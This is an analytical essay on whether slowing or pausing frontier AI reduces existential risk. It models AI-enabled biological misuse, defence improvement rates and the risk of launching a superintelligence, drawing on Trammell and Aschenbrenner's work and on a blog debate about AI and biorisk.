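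The best argument for speed comes from economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a model in which the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Each level of technology brings both dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens, and protections, such as vaccines and quick detection of new diseases. Some levels are riskier than others, and the world has to pass through all of them in order.

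Each level then contributes its hazard multiplied by the time the world spends there. A level with a hazard of 0.4% a year adds 0.8 percentage points of risk if the world takes two years to get through it, and 0.4 if the world takes one.

To add this up over every level, Trammell and Aschenbrenner change the variable from time to technology. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly hazard at that level, and v(A) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. A small step dA takes a time of dA / v(A), so

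total hazard = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / v(A)] dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so raising it at any level lowers the total risk, even when the next level is more dangerous than the present one. People living through an acceleration would get through the danger sooner, but they might conclude that their chances had got worse because they would see the yearly hazard climb.

The argument works only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard settles at any level above zero, a catastrophe happens sooner or later, whatever the speed of progress. Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because it fixes the hazard at its present level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnology risks of the past century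 again, and with enough repeats one would end in catastrophe. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it is much less relevant to a two-year pause.

The next version of the growth model includes a government that can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so the government spends more on safety. The hazard rises for a while and then falls. In an illustrative simulation, with today's hazard set at 0.1% a year, instantly jumping ahead by ten years of technology raises the chance of long-run survival by roughly 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. That gain is far smaller than the 20% launch risk in the illustrative delay model, and the growth simulation doesn't include superintelligence.

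### When speed doesn't help

The result depends on safety improving with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it improves with the calendar instead. The hazard is

δ = A × x, where x = 1 / (1 + t)²

Here t is time and x is the policies and tools that get better each year, however fast technology A advances. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k with k below 1, the total hazard is 1 / (1 − k). With k at 0.5, the total is 2 and the chance of survival is exp(−2), or about 14%. With k at 1.5, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. The scale is arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. Faster progress is fatal in this example because the world reaches dangerous levels of technology before the safety tools are ready.

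That is closer to the situation of a government thinking about slowing AI than the simplest model, which speeds up or slows down everything at once. During a slowdown of frontier AI, factories could still make masks, and legislatures could still require DNA suppliers to screen orders. The extra time can also make things worse, since existing models would keep spreading through open weights and cheaper computing.

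The argument for speed also weakens when the danger comes from the act of advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on speed, in proportion to v^ζ. The time spent at each level is proportional to 1/v, so the risk at each level is proportional to

v^(ζ − 1)

When ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk. This is the case in Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technology, where each experiment has a fixed chance of causing a disaster, however many others are under way. Running the same experiments three years later doesn't lower the risk, though skipping the most dangerous ones does. Doubling the speed doubles the total risk when ζ is 2 and cuts it by about 29% when ζ is one half.

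Launching a superintelligence is a risk of this kind, and a rushed launch may well be disproportionately dangerous. Misuse is mainly a state risk, but faster progress probably increases it somewhat too, because hospitals and police have less time to adjust to each new model.

In the version of the model that Trammell and Aschenbrenner study, good policy widens the range of conditions under which faster progress lowers total risk. They point out that this depends on safety measures that cover many risks at once. For example, a city that tests its wastewater for new diseases gets some protection against an accident at any lab, and monitoring two labs at once costs no more than monitoring one. By contrast, every lab has to buy its own protective equipment.

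They also assume that the government chooses its safety policy well, even if it doesn't care much about the distant future. They conclude that slowing technology lowers the total risk only if a policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. For AI, such a failure is fairly easy to imagine. The US review of new frontier models is still voluntary and reportedly leaves out open ones.

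### The argument that AI makes biology more dangerous first

The blog post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) disputes that developers should hurry to build superintelligence to save people from engineered pandemics. It accepts that an aligned superintelligence could do this, but argues that AI will raise the danger before one is built.

In the blogger's view, nobody today can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because biology hasn't advanced far enough. Without AI, people will probably have the necessary knowledge within a hundred years. If AI fits a century of research into a decade, they will have it by 2036, even if every AI system refuses to help with weapons, because a scientist who wanted to kill everyone could use what the rest of the field had learned. The blogger doubts that AI could advance biology without advancing the dangerous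 parts too.

The blogger concedes that the world of 2036 with AI might be no riskier than the world of 2126 without it. If the hazard depended only on the state of biology, getting there ten times faster would lower the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. The argument against speed therefore depends on response time, because scientists would have much less time to notice a danger, and governments to act on it, in a decade than in a century.

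The blogger also argues that the balance between attack and defence doesn't matter here, since the ability to cause extinction will rise from about zero whichever side has the advantage. That seems wrong for estimating total risk, because defences certainly affect an attack's chance of killing everyone, even if they may not affect whether the attack is possible at all.

The post's most useful point is the trade-off between biological risk and the risk of AI takeover. AI adds to the biological danger until it is strong enough to shut that danger down, so minimizing biological risk means making the dangerous stage as short as possible. But a short stage leaves little time to solve alignment, so the worlds with the least AI-enhanced biological risk have the most risk of AI takeover. People who expect slow progress in AI, and so worry less about takeover, should expect a longer period of biological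 danger.

Even if the blogger is right about all of this, slowing AI wouldn't necessarily reduce biological risk, because slower progress through the dangerous stage gives defenders more time but also gives attackers more years to try. The blogger concludes only that biological risk isn't a good reason to speed AI up, which is easier to defend.

### Replies

Commenters on the post raised several objections. One argues that in hacking, defenders with even slightly earlier access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos can repair every flaw it can find before attackers have it, and asks why anyone should assume the same approach will fail for other dangers.

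Giving defenders early access could easily fail in biology. Even in hacking, early access does less for organisations that are slow to install fixes, and no software update can protect a population from a virus. Another commenter, who is otherwise critical of the post, expects defenders to win in cybersecurity but finds the evidence on biosecurity discouraging, partly because an attack could target ecosystems as well as people. Developers do restrict some scientific models. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had offered a new AI scientist only to a few partners. Such access could help researchers design a vaccine sooner, but it would do less to speed up trials and manufacturing.

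A second criticism is that, although speeding up all of science speeds up biological danger, there are more options than accelerating AI or not. Developers could collect the right data to train systems specifically for defence, and governments could use them to watch for dangerous orders or spot an outbreak early. The commenter who suggests this thinks it would gain a lot of time, though not an unlimited amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a compatible point about technology in general, that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. BlueDot's *Enhancing Biosecurity with AI Agents* lists some work with little obvious use to an attacker, such as far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for disinfecting air, but warns that few people are applying AI to such work yet.

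This seems the strongest of the replies, because defensive work can lower the hazard at any speed of AI progress. But it is a reply to the claim that AI must make biology more dangerous, not an argument for faster frontier AI, because existing models may already be good enough for much of the defensive work.

The last objection is that the same argument would justify opposing the Internet, most of biology and perhaps education. The Internet made dangerous knowledge easier to find, and it helped isolated people discover extreme ideas and others who shared them. One commenter guesses that it at least quadrupled the relevant risks. Yet a 1995 post calling for an end to the Internet on these grounds would look absurd today.

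The comparison does show that we can't justify stopping something just because it speeds up science and science can be dangerous. The record since 1995 is also fairly reassuring. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the US produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet its deadliest modern bioweapon attack is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Even if the Internet quadrupled the danger, it did so from a very low level. But a good record with well-known pathogens is weak evidence about a technology that could create new ones, and the Internet didn't compress a century of biology into ten years. The blogger doesn't call for an end to science either, and takes no firm view on whether biology research does more harm than good.

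The same commenter suspects that people who mainly fear AI takeover have adopted biological risk as a convenient extra argument. Some may have, which would be a reason to check the argument carefully, but their motives don't affect how fast defences improve.

### The same stage at half speed

An example shows how much the answer depends on defences. Suppose that at normal speed the dangerous stage runs from year 2 to year 4, counting from today, and that AI-enabled misuse during it has a 0.4% yearly chance of causing extinction. This is the deliberately high figure used before, and halving it would halve every result without changing which policy is best. At half speed, the stage runs from year 4 to year 8.

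If defences improve only when AI does, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the hazard stays at 0.4% throughout the stage at either speed. Halving the speed then doubles the total risk, from 0.8% to 1.6%.

Now suppose that defences improve with calendar time and halve the hazard every two years, starting today. Halving the speed of progress then lowers the total risk from 0.29% to 0.22%, because the hazard has already fallen to a quarter of today's level by the time the longer stage begins. If defences take ten years to halve the hazard, halving the speed raises the total from 0.65% to 1.06%.

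Half speed lowers the risk from misuse if defenders halve the hazard in less than about 2.9 years, and raises it if they take longer. If u is the fraction of the hazard that remains after two years, the normal-speed total is proportional to u − u² and the half-speed total to u² − u⁴. They break even when u + u² = 1, which makes u about 0.618. A hazard that falls to 61.8% in two years halves in about 2.9 years.

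The hazard could also grow with calendar time, because dangerous models spread faster than defenders can respond. If the hazard doubled every ten years, halving the speed of progress would raise the total risk from 0.99% to 2.43%.

Half speed delays protection by four years. At 0.4% a year, that would add 1.6 points of misuse risk if the slowdown avoided none of it. If defences improve only with AI, the increase is 0.8 points, so the avoidable share of that risk is 50%. The share is about 74% if defences halve the hazard every ten years, and slightly above 100% if they halve it every two years, because the slowdown then removes more misuse risk than the extra years add.

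Half speed also adds four years of older dangers, or 0.4 points at 0.1% a year, but it gives alignment researchers more time. If launch risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, as in the earlier examples, it is 13.4% after four years and 9.0% after eight, an improvement of 4.4 points. Even in the case where misuse doubles, the extra risk from misuse and older dangers together is much smaller, at 1.2 points.

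But alignment research may not advance just because time passes, either. Bostrom assumes that it goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In the extreme case where safety progress depends entirely on how advanced AI is, launch risk would be 13.4% at both speeds, so half speed would raise other risk by up to 1.2 percentage points without lowering launch risk. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on at least one kind of safety work, in alignment or in defence against misuse, progressing well in the extra years without better AI.

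### Pausing before the stage or inside it

Progress at half speed lengthens the dangerous stage and everything before it. A pause adds all its time at one point, so its timing matters a great deal. The table shows total misuse risk, in percent, for half speed, a two-year pause just before the dangerous stage, and a two-year pause halfway through it.

| Policy | Dangerous stage | Defences improve only with AI | Defences halve the hazard every 10 years | Defences halve the hazard every 2 years |
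|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Years 2–4 | 0.80% | 0.65% | 0.29% |
| Half speed | Years 4–8 | 1.60% | 1.06% | 0.22% |
| Two-year pause before the stage | Years 4–6 | 0.80% | 0.57% | 0.14% |
| Two-year pause halfway through | Years 2–6 | 1.60% | 1.22% | 0.43% |

A pause before the stage never increases the risk from misuse here, because the stage still lasts two years and people have better defences when it begins. But the pause adds 0.2 points of risk from older dangers, which is more than the reduction in misuse risk in every column. Even a well-timed pause is therefore worthwhile only if alignment research also lowers the risk, though at the assumed rate two more years of that research would remove 2.4 points of launch risk.

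A pause halfway through the dangerous stage makes misuse worse in every column, even when defences improve quickly, because people face the danger from the same starting date but protection arrives two years later. Bostrom has this situation in mind when he warns that a pause could prolong exposure to the dangers of existing AI.

Late 2026 doesn't fit neatly into either row. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity* describes how quickly judgments changed. In December 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions concluded that current AI models posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models were approaching its "high" risk level. The next month, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons by a factor of 2.53, and it adopted stronger safeguards. Anthropic now judges that its best models have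 passed its threshold for help with known weapons, but not its threshold for replacing rare experts.

The dangerous stage for known pathogens has therefore probably begun, while the stage that matters most for extinction probably hasn't. A pause now would fall inside the first and before the second. Whether that is good timing depends on how the present danger compares with the danger ahead. For a short pause, misuse risk falls if

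r × R > m

where m is this year's misuse hazard, R is all the misuse hazard still to come before protection arrives, and r is the continuous yearly rate at which better defences cut the hazard (about 0.69 divided by the halving time in years). The pause costs another year at today's hazard, and everything after it meets better defences.

If defences halve the hazard every ten years, so that r is about 7%, and later models will bring 0.8% of extinction risk in total, the left-hand side is about 0.055% a year. The upper estimate for today's extinction hazard from AI-enabled biological misuse was 0.04% a year, and the lower one was 2,000 times smaller. On these assumptions, a pause now would lower the risk from misuse, narrowly at the upper estimate and comfortably at the lower. But the 0.8% is invented, and if later models would bring only 0.08%, the left-hand side would be 0.0055% a year and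 a pause would raise the risk at the upper estimate.

For hacking, a delay looks more like a pause inside the dangerous stage, since criminals are already using the models. But cybersecurity defenders may also improve faster. If they halved the danger every year, r would be about 69%, and a pause would help as long as the remaining hazard equaled at least 1.4 years at today's level. A large software company might manage that pace, but most hospitals almost certainly won't.

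The total risk also depends on how a pause ends. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that computing power would build up during a pause, so AI capabilities could jump almost overnight when developers resumed. In the simplest growth model, a jump lowers the total risk because the world spends almost no time at the dangerous levels. A jump looks much worse if rushing is itself dangerous, since developers would have to align new systems after hardly any time to study the intermediate ones. A gradual restart would avoid the jump but lengthen the dangerous stage.

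A pause might also end too soon. Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore and supports a pause, warned in September 2026 that developers would probably resume too soon, and that this would kill everyone. An early end is less of a problem for misuse than for alignment. Every month of a pause before the severe stage gives biological defenders another month to prepare, and they keep that benefit whenever the pause ends. But if alignment needs a long pause, a short one may leave launch risk high and use up the political support for another.

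### How fast are biological defences improving?

The result of the half-speed example depends on whether defences can halve the hazard in less than about three years. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of that rate for biology, and most of the existing evidence is opinion.

A commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the US is less ready for a pandemic now than before Covid-19, with lower trust in health authorities, smaller budgets and little investment in cleaner air or routine sewage testing. BlueDot similarly describes the world as far behind in its ability to prevent an engineered pandemic or even respond to one. But a commenter on *AI Pause*, a post in favour of pausing as soon as possible, doubts that people are less prepared than in 2020. This commenter thinks the next pandemic is unlikely to resemble Covid, and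 that the public might take it more seriously at the start, especially if it were more dangerous to children. Neither commenter measures preparedness, and they are partly discussing different things, since a government can cut its testing budget while its citizens become quicker to stay at home.

*AI and Biorisk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, points to basic gaps in biosecurity that are unrelated to AI and that better oversight could close. This supports the case for a slowdown, because governments could work on these gaps during a pause without waiting for better models. But it also means that many of the gaps have stayed open for reasons other than lack of time, so a government that has put off screening rules for years may put them off for another two.

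The best available estimates come from forecasts in which closed, well-guarded models and mandatory screening cut the yearly epidemic risk by about two thirds. These measures would take effect all at once, so how much they reduce the total risk depends on when they start. Suppose they also cut the extinction hazard in the half-speed example by two thirds, which is optimistic for attacks by skilled groups, and nothing else changes. If they took effect in year 4, the total risk would be 0.53% at half speed and 0.80% at normal speed, where they would come just too late to reduce it.

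Half speed lowers the risk from misuse only if the measures take effect between year 3 and year 5. If they come earlier, people get most of the benefit at normal speed too, and slowing down mainly prolongs exposure to the risk. If they come later, too much of the longer stage passes without them. For instance, if they took effect in year 6, the total risk would be 1.07% at half speed, compared with 0.80% at normal speed. A government that cites biological defence as a reason to slow AI therefore needs to set a schedule for the defences and keep to it.

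AI could speed up some of this work, particularly the design of vaccines and tests, and a slowdown would hold back the parts that need stronger models. Stronger models would do less to speed up manufacturing and installation. New ventilation, for example, takes roughly as long to fit whether a model from 2026 or 2028 designed it. Biological defence therefore seems to depend more on elapsed time than cybersecurity does, so extra time may be more valuable for it. But sustaining even the break-even pace until year 8, when the half-speed stage ends, would mean removing about 85% of the hazard, and screening and safeguards together remove only about two thirds.
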